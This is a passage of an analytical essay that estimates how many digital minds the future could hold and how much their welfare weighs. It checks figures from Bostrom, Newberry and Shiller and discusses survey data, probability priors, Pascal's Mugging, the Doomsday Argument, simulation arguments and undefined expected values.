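The arithmetic is sound. At room temperature, the Landauer limit allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule, which is consistent with the figure in step 3. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, also gives 10⁸⁵ operations and 10⁵⁸ lives.

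Bostrom's estimate for biological humans is much smaller. About 10³⁵ people could live if a tenth of the stars had a planet that could support a billion people for a billion years. Digital minds therefore look 10²³ times more efficient, but the comparison is unequal because these humans use only the surfaces of planets, while the computers use all the starlight. Housing people in huge rotating space stations would raise the biological figure to about 10⁴³.

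The total depends heavily on engineering assumptions. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* starts from 10⁴² operations per second per star, 100,000 times fewer than Bostrom assumes. It arrives at 10⁵⁴ years of life, or 10⁵² lives of a century each, which is a million times fewer lives than Bostrom's figure. One reader of the online post argues that waiting for the universe to cool could allow 10³⁰ times more computation. Bostrom's figure also assumes there are no aliens, but another reader points out that expanding alien civilisations might claim most of the stars first.

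The figure of 10⁵⁸ is a possible number of lives. To get an expected number, one would have to multiply it by the chance that a civilisation survives, reaches the stars and chooses to fill them with emulations, and by the chance that emulations have experiences. The figure can serve as N in the basic sum, but its derivation doesn't help to set p.

### Newberry's expected number

Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimated the expected number of future lives and found no serious earlier attempt to do so. The estimate covers four scenarios, in which humanity stays on Earth, settles the Solar System, settles the Milky Way, or spreads through the "affectable universe", meaning every galaxy it could still influence. For each scenario, Newberry multiplied the number of centuries humanity lasts by the number of people who can be alive at once, counting one life per person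 per century.

Newberry estimates the number of possible digital minds from the energy available to run them. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If digital minds are equally efficient and get 1% of the Sun's output, or about 10²⁴ watts, roughly 10²³ could run at once. Multiplying by the number of stars in the galaxy, and then by about 8 billion galaxies, gives the larger scenarios. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) puts the number of reachable galaxies at 1 to 10 billion, so Newberry's figure is within the usual range.

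| Scenario | Centuries (digital case) | Digital minds at once | Digital lives in total | Biological lives in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ |
| Solar System | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ | 10²⁷ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Affectable universe | 10¹⁰ | 10⁴⁴ | 10⁵⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

Some of these figures contain mistakes. For Earth, Newberry divides the power by 12 watts per mind instead of 20, which gives 140 trillion minds instead of 85 trillion, but this error is harmless. A larger error affects the biological column. The Solar System could support about 2 × 10¹⁹ people, so 10¹¹ similar stars could support about 2 × 10³⁰, but Newberry gives 10²⁵. Correcting this raises the biological totals to about 10⁴¹ for the Milky Way and 10⁵⁰ for the affectable universe. Digital minds then outnumber biological people by about 10,000 to 1 at any one time in every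 scenario, as expected, since both populations grow in proportion to the available light.

Newberry's main result is that the future holds about 10³⁰ lives in expectation, which is hard to reconcile with the table. The largest scenario contains 10⁵⁴ digital lives, so anyone whose credence in it is above 10⁻²⁴ should expect more than 10³⁰. For the Milky Way scenario, a credence above 10⁻¹⁵ is enough. Newberry calls it "unduly sceptical" to think intergalactic travel close to impossible, and even a 1% credence in the largest scenario would imply 10⁵² expected lives. The 10³⁰ figure matches the number of digital lives in the Solar System scenario and is better read as the size of that scenario than as an expected value.

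Read that way, it also means that the Sun would have to support the 10³⁰ minds in the worked example for a billion years or more. The biological total estimated earlier was about 10¹² human-life-equivalents a year in absolute size, or 10²¹ over a billion years. The break-even probability is then 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻¹⁶, and at a probability of one in a trillion, the biological side would be 1,000 times larger than the digital side. To keep the original result, the 10³⁰ minds would have to live within about a century, which would take far more than one star.

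Newberry also works out what an "extremely conservative reader" should expect. This reader gives the Solar System scenario a chance of 1 in 10,000 and the two larger ones no chance at all. Only a trillionth of humanity's resources go to digital minds, which are a billion times as efficient as biological people. Newberry reports a result of 10²⁸ lives, but the listed inputs don't produce it:

- biological lives: 10⁻⁴ × 10²⁷ = 10²³
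- digital lives: 10²³ × 10⁻¹² × 10⁹ = 10²⁰

The total is about 10²³, which is 100,000 times too small to match, though still a trillion times the number of people who have ever lived. But 99.9% of those expected lives are biological, so this reader has no reason to think that digital minds dominate the future. Digital minds would dominate only if their share of resources multiplied by their efficiency exceeded one. With the 10,000-fold efficiency in the corrected table, they would need more than one ten-thousandth of all resources.

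Assigning the larger scenarios a probability of exactly zero also greatly lowers the expected number of lives. If the reader gave the Milky Way scenario a one-in-a-trillion chance, the corrected figures would add 10²⁹ expected biological lives, a million times the previous total.

### How many digital minds there could be by 2050

Near-term estimates can draw on more evidence, because some of the products and chips already exist. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, written for Rethink Priorities, Shiller (2026) makes projections up to 2050. Shiller counts AI systems that have enough of five observable traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to navigate an environment, the ability to learn and grow, and general intelligence. Shiller doesn't try to settle which systems are conscious. Each system scores 1 to 3 on each trait, and its "mindedness" is its total score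 squared, divided by 225 (the square of the highest possible total, 15). A virtual friend might score 3 on four traits and 2 on navigation, which gives 14² / 225, or 0.87.

Shiller uses two methods to estimate how many digital minds there could be. The demand method estimates how many people would adopt each of several possible products, such as virtual friends, therapists, secretaries, robots and game characters. The supply method projects the growth of AI computing power and assumes that digital minds use 0.01% of it in the moderate case and 0.1% in the optimistic case.

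| Year | Demand, median | Demand, 97.5th percentile | Supply, moderate | Supply, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million | 508 million |
| 2035 | 253 million | 20 billion | 532 million | 13.8 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 42.5 billion | 1.7 billion | 113 billion |
| 2045 | 874 million | 62.6 billion | 2.2 billion | 249 billion |

By 2050 the two high columns reach 91 billion and 284 billion. The supply figures assume that a mind needs as much computation as Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023. If each mind needed as much as a human brain, the same chips would probably support thousands of times fewer minds. But Shiller expects demand to limit the number of minds more than supply does, since computing power should be plentiful for most uses people are likely to want.

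In the median projection, most digital minds are companions and assistants for consumers. Their number is limited by the number of humans, because each person has time for only so many. The expected number depends much more on unlikely scenarios in which AI workers or participants in simulations become extremely common, since they have no comparable limit. Suppose there is a 99% chance of a billion minds and a 1% chance of a trillion. The expected number is then about 11 billion, and 10 billion of that comes from the unlikely case. The same is true of the basic sum, but with much smaller probabilities.

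None of these figures is astronomical. If all 284 billion minds in the most optimistic projection were sentient, ran continuously and had as much welfare per year as a fully happy human, their total welfare would be about 40 times humanity's today. That is only 0.4% of the size of the total for all biological life, which comes mostly from soil animals. Whether digital minds could outweigh all biological life therefore depends on what happens after 2050, or on digital minds having far more welfare than humans.

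### Copies and shared hardware

Counting digital minds is harder than counting animals, because programs can share hardware or move between machines. A single model on one cluster of chips might act as a different virtual friend for each of a hundred users. Shiller counts this as a hundred minds, one for each relationship, but one could instead count the model as a single mind. One could also count hours of activity. Shiller estimates that each friend is used for six hours a week, so a hundred would be active for 600 hours a week, as much as three or four minds that never switch off.

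Caviola and Saad considered giving their survey participants a rule for telling one digital mind from another, but couldn't find a suitable one. Some participants raised the problem themselves. One found it plausible that today's language models already have experiences, scattered in small amounts across a huge number of brief moments. Another suggested that all of a company's datacentres together might have one internal experience, possibly an important one.

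Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy of a mind might be a new person or another instance of the same one. If copies go on having identical experiences and duplicates count only once, the digital term could be much smaller. For example, if the 10³⁰ minds in the worked example consisted of a million identical copies of each distinct mind, only 10²⁴ would count, and the digital term would fall to 10¹², a hundredth of the biological term. This problem doesn't arise for copies once their lives have diverged.

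Short lives can inflate the count as well. Shulman and Bostrom expect that economic pressure could lead companies to frequently delete digital minds and replace them with newer versions. A machine that ran a new mind every day would host about 36,500 minds in a century, but they would have only a century of experience between them. Counting years of experience avoids this, as long as d is also the welfare per year. However, it may leave out a harm if death is bad in itself or if it is unfair for a mind that could live for centuries to get only a day.

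Bostrom's calculation mostly avoids these puzzles by counting computations, but it requires an estimate of how much computation makes up a year of experience, which is also uncertain. His figure of 10¹⁸ operations per second is 1,000 times the 10¹⁵ that Caviola and Saad cite for a human brain.

### Welfare per mind

The worked example gives each digital mind the welfare of one human life, but d could be much larger. Shulman and Bostrom describe several ways this might happen, though some raise only the number of lives that given resources can support. For example, if the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as much life. Newberry's and Bostrom's population figures already include this kind of efficiency.

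Running minds faster leaves total welfare about the same for a given amount of hardware. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed might have 1,000 times the welfare per calendar year, but it would need roughly 1,000 times as much hardware, which could otherwise run 1,000 minds at ordinary speed. Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ counts subjective centuries, so multiplying it by a speed advantage would count speed twice.

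The total value could be larger if digital minds feel more pleasure than humans do. Human pleasures fade with boredom and tolerance, probably because evolution selected for reproduction instead of happiness, and designers could leave those limits out of digital minds. Digital minds might also have more intense pleasures than any human. Shulman and Bostrom argue that evolution favored extreme pain over extreme pleasure because a few seconds in a fire can cost an animal all its future offspring, while no single meal or mating brings a comparable gain. An engineered mind could have pleasures as strong as the worst pains, but its designers could presumably also build one that suffers more than any human can.

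If welfare instead consists of getting what one wants, designers could create a mind that wants only for the universe to contain at least fourteen stars. That desire is already satisfied, so the mind's life would go perfectly. Some versions of the theory exclude unreasonable desires, but Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could also have ordinary human desires in forms that are easy to satisfy. If welfare includes knowledge, friendship or achievement, digital minds might exceed humans in those too.

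Most of Caviola and Saad's participants doubted that minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare would contribute much within ten years of the first digital mind. One response was that welfare, by its nature, may not allow such extremes. Even a factor of 1,000 in d would be small compared with the uncertainty about N, since Newberry's Solar System figure and Bostrom's total differ by a factor of 10²⁸.

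### Breaking the probability into a chain

For an astronomically large digital population to contribute welfare, four things have to be true. Computers can have experiences. Someone creates computers that do. They spread to astronomical numbers. And the minds in that huge population can fare well or badly. The probability p is the product of the four, each one estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

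p = P(possible) × P(created) × P(astronomically many) × P(has welfare)

**Digital experience is possible.** This condition has the most support. Caviola and Saad report a median answer of 90%, and the most common answer was 100%. In *Why digital minds could be a big deal*, Saad gives a lower figure of about 70% for the chance that AI systems can matter morally for their own sake. That figure includes some chance that they could matter without having experiences.

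Saad argues that human experience varies with what the brain does, and apparently not with biological details that leave its functioning unchanged, since the same kind of experience recurs reliably despite constant variation in cells and neurotransmitters. Computers can implement a very wide range of functions, so they can probably implement whichever ones produce experience. Saad doesn't regard this as a proof. *Digital Minds* lists some theories on which only living things can be conscious, or on which conventional computers lack some necessary physical property. If one of those theories is right, more computing power won't make conventional computers conscious. But someone would have to be very confident in such a theory to put the probability that computers can be conscious below 1%.

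**Someone creates digital minds.** The survey's median estimates were 90% that digital minds are possible and 73% that they will be created. Dividing the second by the first gives roughly an 80% chance of creation if they are possible, though dividing one median by another is only a rough guide. The median estimates by date were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. The most common reason for doubt was that a catastrophe might come first. Other participants mentioned regulation or a deliberate decision not to create minds that people would then have duties to.

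Caviola and Saad warn of bias in their sample. They recruited through digital minds research groups, AI policy organisations and similar networks, and the answers differ by background. The median probability of digital minds by 2040 was about 50% among both digital minds researchers and AI experts, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among professional forecasters. There were only seven forecasters, so their figure could easily be off, but a more typical group of experts might well have given lower estimates. However, they also cite a larger survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, in which AI researchers and the US public both gave 2050 as the median year by which AI systems with experience are as likely as not to exist.

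The philosopher David Chalmers suggested in 2023 that the language models of the time had perhaps a 5% to 10% chance of being conscious, rising to at least 25% for systems within a decade, which are all far higher probabilities than one in a trillion.

There is little evidence on whether digital minds would spread to astronomical numbers. Caviola and Saad asked participants how long digital minds would take to reach the collective welfare capacity of various numbers of humans. The median answers were five years for a billion humans and ten years for a trillion. Even excluding people who answered "never", the mean for a trillion was nearly 500 years, because a few participants expected very slow growth. The question assumed that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, which would itself be evidence that digital minds are easy to make.

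A population of 10³⁰ would be a billion billion times larger than a trillion (10¹²), and the survey gives no estimate for populations that large. Some research addresses whether such a population is physically feasible. Armstrong and Sandberg argue in *Eternity in six hours* that a civilisation spanning a star could fairly easily launch a project to colonise the whole reachable universe. But this is little evidence about whether humanity will become such a civilisation, or whether it would fill its colonies with minds.

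One participant applied a "sci-fi penalty" to very large populations because they sound crazy. Saad replies that this rule of thumb works well for the near future but would have ruled out much of what people later invented. That is a fair reply to someone who dismisses the idea entirely, but it doesn't give a probability, and plenty of technologies that sounded like science fiction never arrived. Priors that shrink with population size are a more principled reason to give huge populations lower probabilities.

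Newberry treats digital minds and space settlement as independent, which probably understates the expected digital population. Machines would survive long journeys better than human bodies, so civilisations with digital minds are more likely to settle space, and those that settle space have more reason to use digital minds.

**The population has welfare.** A system might be conscious without anything ever feeling good or bad to it. Saad finds it extremely plausible that if AI systems can have experiences, they can have pleasant and unpleasant ones, but designers might still build systems that never do. *Digital Minds* says that few theories of pleasure and pain are specific enough for researchers to test a computer for either. So researchers have arguments about whether digital minds could have welfare, but very little evidence about how many would have it, or how much.

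If one accepts the 73% chance of creation and gives even odds that the resulting population has welfare, then p = 10⁻¹² requires the chance that digital minds spread to astronomical numbers to be about three in a trillion. That would be an extremely confident prediction about the far future, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify it. But no good evidence supports a figure of 1% either, so p could be billions of times higher than in the worked example without conflicting with anything known.

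### Does even a 1% chance make digital minds most of what matters?

According to a popular argument, even people who doubt that computers can be conscious should regard digital minds as most of what matters morally. Even if the chance that computers can be conscious is only 1%, there could be so many digital minds that they make up nearly all of the expected number of minds. They could also have better lives than biological beings.

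A 1% chance that digital experience is possible is easy to accept, for the reasons already given, but the argument depends on p, the probability of a huge population of digital minds. If digital minds, once possible, have a one-in-a-million chance of being created and spreading astronomically, p is 1% of one in a million, or one in 100 million.

Whether that is enough depends on where the minds live. The table below gives the break-even probability for several numbers of digital minds alive at one time, assuming that each has as much welfare per year as a fully happy human. The comparison uses the absolute values of the earlier totals for biological life on Earth, which are 7.1 × 10¹³ units per year for all organisms and 7.2 × 10⁹ for humans alone.

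| Digital population | Minds at once | Break-even against all organisms | Break-even against humans alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiller's most optimistic figure for 2050 | 2.8 × 10¹¹ | impossible (above 1) | 0.03 |
| Earth, using 1% of sunlight | 10¹⁴ | 0.7 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Solar System | 10²³ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁴ | 7 × 10⁻²¹ | 7 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| Affectable universe | 10⁴⁴ | 7 × 10⁻³¹ | 7 × 10⁻³⁵ |

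If digital minds stay on Earth, a 1% chance of 10¹⁴ of them gives an expected 10¹² units a year. That is over 100 times humanity's share but only about a seventieth of the total for all organisms, so the argument works against someone who counts only humans but not against someone who accepts the estimates for soil animals. If digital minds fill the Solar System, a 1% chance that they are possible is enough for them to outweigh all organisms, provided the later steps together have a probability above about 7 in 100 million. For the Milky Way, the minimum probability for those steps is less than one in a billion billion.

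These thresholds compare digital minds in space with biological life on Earth, but biological life might spread into space too. In Newberry's Solar System scenario, the Sun could support about 2 × 10¹⁹ humans. If they brought along as many soil animals per person as Earth has now, the biological total would be about 2 × 10²³ units a year, roughly the same as the digital total. Space habitats would probably have much less soil per person than Earth, and digital minds could use more than 1% of the sunlight, either of which would raise the digital share. But showing that nearly all expected minds are digital requires an argument about how civilisations will use their resources, as well as the fact that space is large.

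The claim that digital lives will be better than biological ones is weaker. Designers could make digital lives very good but might have no reason to, and the experts don't agree on whether digital welfare would be positive or negative. The argument doesn't strictly need digital lives to be better, because bad lives can make the digital term just as large in absolute value, as in the worked example with d = −1.

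If digital minds have most of the expected welfare, it follows fairly directly, under the assumptions of the basic sum, that they are most of what matters. Someone who thinks there is no moral reason to create happy beings can reject part of this inference. On that view, a chance of creating 10³⁰ happy minds gives us no reason to create them, but we still have reason to treat well any minds who will exist anyway and to prevent terrible lives. Digital minds could therefore still be the larger concern, for a narrower set of reasons.

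Even if the assumptions of the basic sum hold, knowing that digital minds account for a large share of expected welfare isn't enough to decide what to do, because an action matters only for the difference it makes. Saad gives figures as large as 10⁵⁴, but says only that digital minds would matter on an unfamiliar scale if present actions can have even a modest influence on a future that large. He doesn't predict that such a future will happen or claim that it would be good.

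## When larger populations are less probable

The worked example includes only one possible digital population, 10³⁰ minds, with a probability of one in a trillion. But there might be a million digital minds, or 10²⁰, or 10⁴⁵, and each size has its own probability. If each tenfold increase in size cuts the probability by more than a factor of ten, the largest populations add little to the expected number of minds. They account for most of it if the probability falls more slowly than that.

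### How fast the probability has to fall

A simple formula for the chance that the number of digital minds, N, exceeds some number n is

P(N > n) = n⁻ᵃ

where a sets how steeply the probability falls. With a = 1, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of more than a thousand minds and a one-in-a-million chance of more than a million. Put another way, once a population has passed any given size, its chance of going on to pass ten times that size is 10⁻ᵃ, which is 10% if a = 1.

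The table shows how much each range of sizes adds to the expected number of minds.

| Range of sizes | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 10 to 100 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 0.65 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 22 | 2.3 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 68 | 2.3 | 0.065 |
| All sizes up to 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 69 | 3 |

Each tenfold range of population sizes adds 10¹⁻ᵃ times as much to the expected number as the range before it. If a is below 1, each range adds more than the last. If a is 1, each adds the same amount, and if a is above 1, each adds less. Without an upper limit on population size, the expected number is infinite unless a is above 1.

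In the worked example, a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10³⁰ minds corresponds to a = 0.4, or a 40% chance of success at each of thirty tenfold steps. The break-even probability of 10⁻¹⁶ corresponds to a = 0.53, or about 29% per step. I doubt anyone has good intuitions about the difference between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁶, but 40% and 29% are easier to argue about.

The steepness, a, can vary with population size. Reaching a trillion minds might be fairly easy, while going much further requires settling space. Suppose there is a 1% chance of more than a trillion minds, and a = 1 above that size. Populations between a trillion and 10³⁰ then add about 4 × 10¹¹ expected minds, less than 1% of the biological term of 10¹⁴. If a = 0.5 above a trillion instead, they add 10¹⁹.

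Probability theory doesn't require the steeper fall. The probabilities of all sizes must add up to one, but they can do so for any a above zero. A preference for simple hypotheses doesn't guarantee the steeper fall either. *Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the usual rule, which halves a hypothesis's starting probability for every extra bit needed to state it. A hypothesis would need about 100 extra bits to offset a factor of 10³⁰. It is hard to see where they would come from, because filling a solar system with computers seems to require a lot of engineering but no new laws of nature.

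Growth and survival rates give a better estimate of a. If a population doubles every century and has a 10% chance of extinction in each century, a is only 0.15. If the population stops growing, it can add more lives only by lasting longer, and a constant risk of extinction then makes the probability of reaching a given total fall faster than any power of that total. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that common estimates of the value of preventing extinction are too high partly because they ignore background risk and population dynamics. These two factors also affect the digital term.

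### A penalty on influence

The economist Robin Hanson responded to Pascal's Mugging by proposing a different kind of steep fall in probability. He argued that very few people can ever be in the position the mugger describes, where handing over a wallet decides the fate of X people. Yudkowsky calls this a "leverage penalty" and makes it more precise. Suppose that at most ten people can share responsibility for an outcome, and at most ten such outcomes can settle any one person's fate. A randomly chosen person then has at most a 100/X chance of deciding the fate of X people. Multiplying by X gives at most 100 lives in expectation, however large X is.

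This penalty has the same form as a = 1, so the total over possibilities of every size still has no limit. Yudkowsky therefore combines it with the penalty on complexity.

The penalty can also make people unreasonably stubborn. Yudkowsky imagines a mugger who offers to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) and then tears open the sky to prove his powers. Someone who started with a probability of one in a googolplex still can't believe him, because no human could take in enough evidence. The same person would have to reject a well-tested theory of dark energy if it implied that our descendants could number a googolplex.

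The problem disappears for populations of more ordinary size. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that its fate depends on the roughly 100 billion humans who have lived so far. The prior probability of being one of those humans is about 10⁻⁶⁸. But looking around a room on Earth gives strong evidence that you are one of them, if few of the later beings have experiences like yours.

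Hanson's penalty applies to influence, and the digital term doesn't depend on anyone's influence. A population of 10³⁰ minds could exist and have welfare without any one person controlling it, and an alien civilisation could create it without human involvement. The penalty therefore leaves the digital term at 10¹⁸, but it could greatly reduce the expected effect of a donation or a career.

The two questions are harder to separate if the digital minds would be our descendants. A huge future population would then imply that the people alive before it had unusual influence, so doubting their influence would be a reason to doubt that the population will exist. Yudkowsky's answer still seems right for a population of the size in the worked example. Being one of 10¹¹ early humans followed by 10³⁰ later minds is very improbable in advance, but ordinary experience can establish it.

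One could instead assign lower probabilities to larger amounts of value, whoever controls them, which would reduce the digital term. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends this as the most promising way to justify refusing the mugger, while granting that it would still permit some long-shot gambles and that evidence could outweigh the penalty. But wanting to avoid a mugging is a poor reason to hold a belief about how many minds will exist, because that number doesn't depend on what is convenient for ethics.

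### Shrinking extreme estimates

GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), by Holden Karnofsky, gives a statistical reason for distrusting large numbers. A restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars is probably worse than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. A beer-rating site adjusts for this by adding ten imaginary average reviews, at 3.66 stars each, to every beer's real reviews. If we did the same for the restaurants, the first would score about 3.97 and the second 4.70.

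Karnofsky applies the same reasoning to estimates of how much good an action does. Start with a prior, meaning a probability distribution based on what one knew before seeing the estimate. If both the prior and the error in the estimate follow normal distributions (bell curves), the best combined figure is an average of the two, with each weighted by one over its variance. Let the prior have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose someone claims that an action has value X, and the claim is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. The weights are 1 and 1/X², so the adjusted value is

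(0 × 1 + X × 1/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X / (X² + 1)

Past a certain point, larger claims have lower expected value. A claim of 1 shrinks to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001.

This result depends almost entirely on the prior. Under this bell curve, a value of 10 is about 2 × 10⁻²² times as likely as a value of 0, so anyone who adopts it has almost ruled out large values before hearing the claim. Karnofsky bases the prior on experience of what actions usually achieve, which is sensible when a stranger asks for money. Experience of population sizes is different, because populations on Earth already range from billions of humans to about 10³⁰ microbes.

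For such quantities, the bell curve is better placed on the number of zeros, and Karnofsky notes that the method extends to logarithms. Suppose a prior centres on 10¹⁰ digital minds, with a standard deviation of three powers of ten, and a physical estimate gives 10³⁰, with an error of six powers of ten. The prior gets four times the weight of the estimate, so the central guess falls from 10³⁰ to 10¹⁴. But the combined distribution is still wide enough that its upper end dominates the average. The expected number of minds is about 2 × 10²², and the chance of more than 10³⁰ is about one in a billion, roughly 1,000 times the probability in the worked example.

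Shrinkage can almost eliminate the digital term or leave it enormous, depending on the shape of the prior. It is still a good reason not to treat 10³⁰ as a known count of minds in the sum. It also risks counting the same doubt twice, because someone who chose p = 10⁻¹² because huge populations seemed far-fetched has already made the adjustment.

### The Doomsday Argument

The Doomsday Argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed, reduces the probability of large future populations based on our place in history. *Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen, 2019) illustrates it with two hypotheses, that 100 billion humans will ever live or that 100 trillion will. Your birth rank, the number of humans born up to and including you, is about 60 billion. A randomly chosen human is 1,000 times more likely to have exactly that rank if only 100 billion humans ever live.

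The argument relies on the Self-Sampling Assumption, under which you reason as if you were a random member of some reference class of observers. If you began 95% confident in the larger total, the odds in its favor would be 19 to 1. Taking your birth rank into account lowers them to 0.019 to 1, so you should then be about 98% confident in the smaller total.

The argument greatly reduces the digital term in the worked example if the reference class includes digital minds. With 10¹¹ humans either way, you would be about 10¹⁹ times more likely to find yourself at your place in the order if the 10³⁰ digital minds never existed. This lowers p from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻³¹ and the digital term from 10¹⁸ human lives to 0.1. In general, the argument divides the probability of a very large population by the population's size. That adds 1 to a, so the expected number of minds is finite however slowly the probability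 originally fell as population size increased.

If the reference class contains only biological humans, though, digital minds do not change p. Bostrom regards this sensitivity to the reference class as a reason to distrust the argument. Mogensen finds this objection less persuasive, since all reasoning from frequencies requires a choice of reference class.

A more direct reply uses the Self-Indication Assumption, which makes a hypothesis more probable in proportion to the number of observers it contains. The hypothesis with 10³⁰ digital minds has 10¹⁹ times as many observers, so the assumption raises its odds from 10⁻¹² to 10⁷. Updating on our birth rank then lowers the odds by the same factor, as long as both steps use the same reference class. The odds return to 10⁻¹², and the digital term in the expected value is again 10¹⁸.

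The Self-Indication Assumption has its own awkward consequence, which Bostrom illustrates with the Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment. Physicists have narrowed the possibilities to two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers in the universe as the other. They are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Most people think the philosopher has made a mistake.

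Mogensen thinks the Doomsday Argument fails anyway. You already know that you occupy a place and time that exactly one observer occupies on either hypothesis, so your birth rank gives no further evidence about the total number of observers. This seems to me a better reply than using one strange assumption to cancel another, but it works only if the future isn't full of digital minds who also seem to themselves to be living your life.

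But Mogensen argues that a related argument still holds. We seem to live in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called the "time of perils", when humanity can destroy itself but has not yet spread to other planets. If so, people alive now are among the most important who will ever live, because they can change the chance of extinction. Ten billion such people would be a tenth of all humans who ever live if the total were 100 billion, but only one in 10,000 if it were 100 trillion. The same calculation as before then gives a 98% chance of the smaller total.

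Mogensen describes two responses. One is to accept that extinction is probably near, which would lower p if digital minds need a surviving civilisation to build them. The other is to become much less confident that we can affect humanity's long-run future. That would leave the digital term unchanged but reduce how much anyone can influence it, as Hanson's penalty does.

### If we are in a simulation

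Advanced civilisations might run many simulations of planets like ours, and the people in them would not know they were digital. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, works out how this possibility affects the case for focusing on the far future.

Suppose there is one real Earth and three detailed simulations of it that end before their people reach space. You have copies in all four, and each makes the same decision. Helping animals today then helps them on four Earths, while trying to improve the far future succeeds at most once, because only the real Earth has a long future. Long simulations take much more computing power than short ones, so Tomasik expects most simulations to be short.

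The value of far-future work divided by the value of near-term work comes to

T × D / (E/N + F)

T is how much more it matters to influence a unit of future experience than a present one, given that future experiences may be more intense or easier to control. D is a discount for how hard the far future is to influence. E is the amount of experience on Earth in the near term. N is the average amount of experience that a civilisation's computers will produce, and F is the fraction of N made up of simulated planets on the verge of colonising space.

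As N grows, E/N approaches zero and the ratio approaches T × D / F. A larger future therefore stops adding to the relative value of far-future work, because it also contains more simulated Earths where near-term help counts. Tomasik's rough guesses of T = 10⁴, D = 10⁻³ and F = 10⁻⁶ make far-future work 10 million times as valuable as near-term work. Without any simulations, and with E/N at 10⁻³⁰, the same T and D would make it 10³¹ times as valuable.

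One objection is that this argument requires near-certainty that we are simulated. Any decent chance that we are on the real Earth, multiplied by the value of an astronomical future, should still outweigh near-term help. Tomasik replies that near-term help also has astronomical effects if vast numbers of copies carry it out, so even a 0.01% chance that the simulation hypothesis is true greatly affects the comparison. This reply depends on treating your decision as one that all your copies make together, and someone who counts only the effects of their own act can reject it.

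None of this reduces the digital term. The simulated people are themselves digital minds, so the argument works only if the digital population is large, and some of the welfare we count as biological might really be digital. The argument does change how much the size of that population should influence our choice between helping now and helping later. By Tomasik's figures, the far future still matters more, although F could easily be wrong by many powers of ten.

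### When the expected value does not exist

In the cases so far, the expected number of minds has been either finite or infinite. But if some enormous futures are good and others are terrible, expected welfare may be undefined. Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that expected welfare is plausibly undefined given our evidence.

The simplest illustration is the Pasadena game, which uses the same coin tosses as the St Petersburg game but alternates gains with losses. The result is worth +2 if the first head comes on the first toss, −2 if on the second, +8/3 if on the third, −4 if on the fourth, and so on. Multiplying each result by its probability gives

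1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …

In this order the sum approaches 0.69. If we count the same terms with two losses after every gain, it approaches 0.35. The gains alone add up to infinity and so do the losses, so we can get any total by choosing the order. Only one of the outcomes will happen, and the game gives us no reason to count them in one order rather than another.

The same thing can happen with a smooth curve. The Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve centred on zero, but its tails are much fatter, and far from the centre they thin out at the rate a = 1. The positive half contributes plus infinity to the expectation and the negative half contributes minus infinity. Infinity minus infinity has no definite value, so the expectation is undefined rather than zero, even though the curve is symmetric. Repeating the gamble doesn't help, since the average of a thousand draws is as spread out as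 a single draw.

Wilkinson gets a similar distribution from a model of the distant future in which civilisation spreads into clusters so far apart that no disaster in one can reach another. Each cluster has some chance of dying out and at least as large a chance of founding a new one. Total value is proportional to the combined lifetimes of all the clusters, and life in them is equally likely to be good or bad on average. He approximates the result with what he calls the Aquila game, whose tails fall at the rate a = 0.5 in both directions. Each tenfold increase in size then adds about three times as much expected good and expected bad as the last.

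Even a tiny credence in this model causes trouble, because combining any ordinary prospect with a tiny chance of the Aquila game gives a prospect with no expected value. Every available action would then have an undefined expected value, and expected value theory could not rank saving a child's life above doing nothing. The basic sum avoids this problem only because it includes a single population size.

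Wilkinson answers several doubts about the model. He thinks we don't know that endless growth is physically impossible. Disasters that would destroy every cluster at once may not be possible. If good futures are more likely than bad ones, the distribution becomes lopsided, but both tails remain infinite.

The tails have the stated shape only if clusters start new ones at exactly the rate at which they die out. If they die out slightly faster, the expected total is finite. If they multiply slightly faster, there is some chance that they never die out and the total is infinite, a kind of case that Wilkinson sets aside. But even if we know that clusters die out faster than they multiply, uncertainty about the rates can make the expected total infinite. The expected total is then proportional to one divided by the gap between the rates, and if our probabilities are spread smoothly over gaps down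 to zero, the average is infinite.

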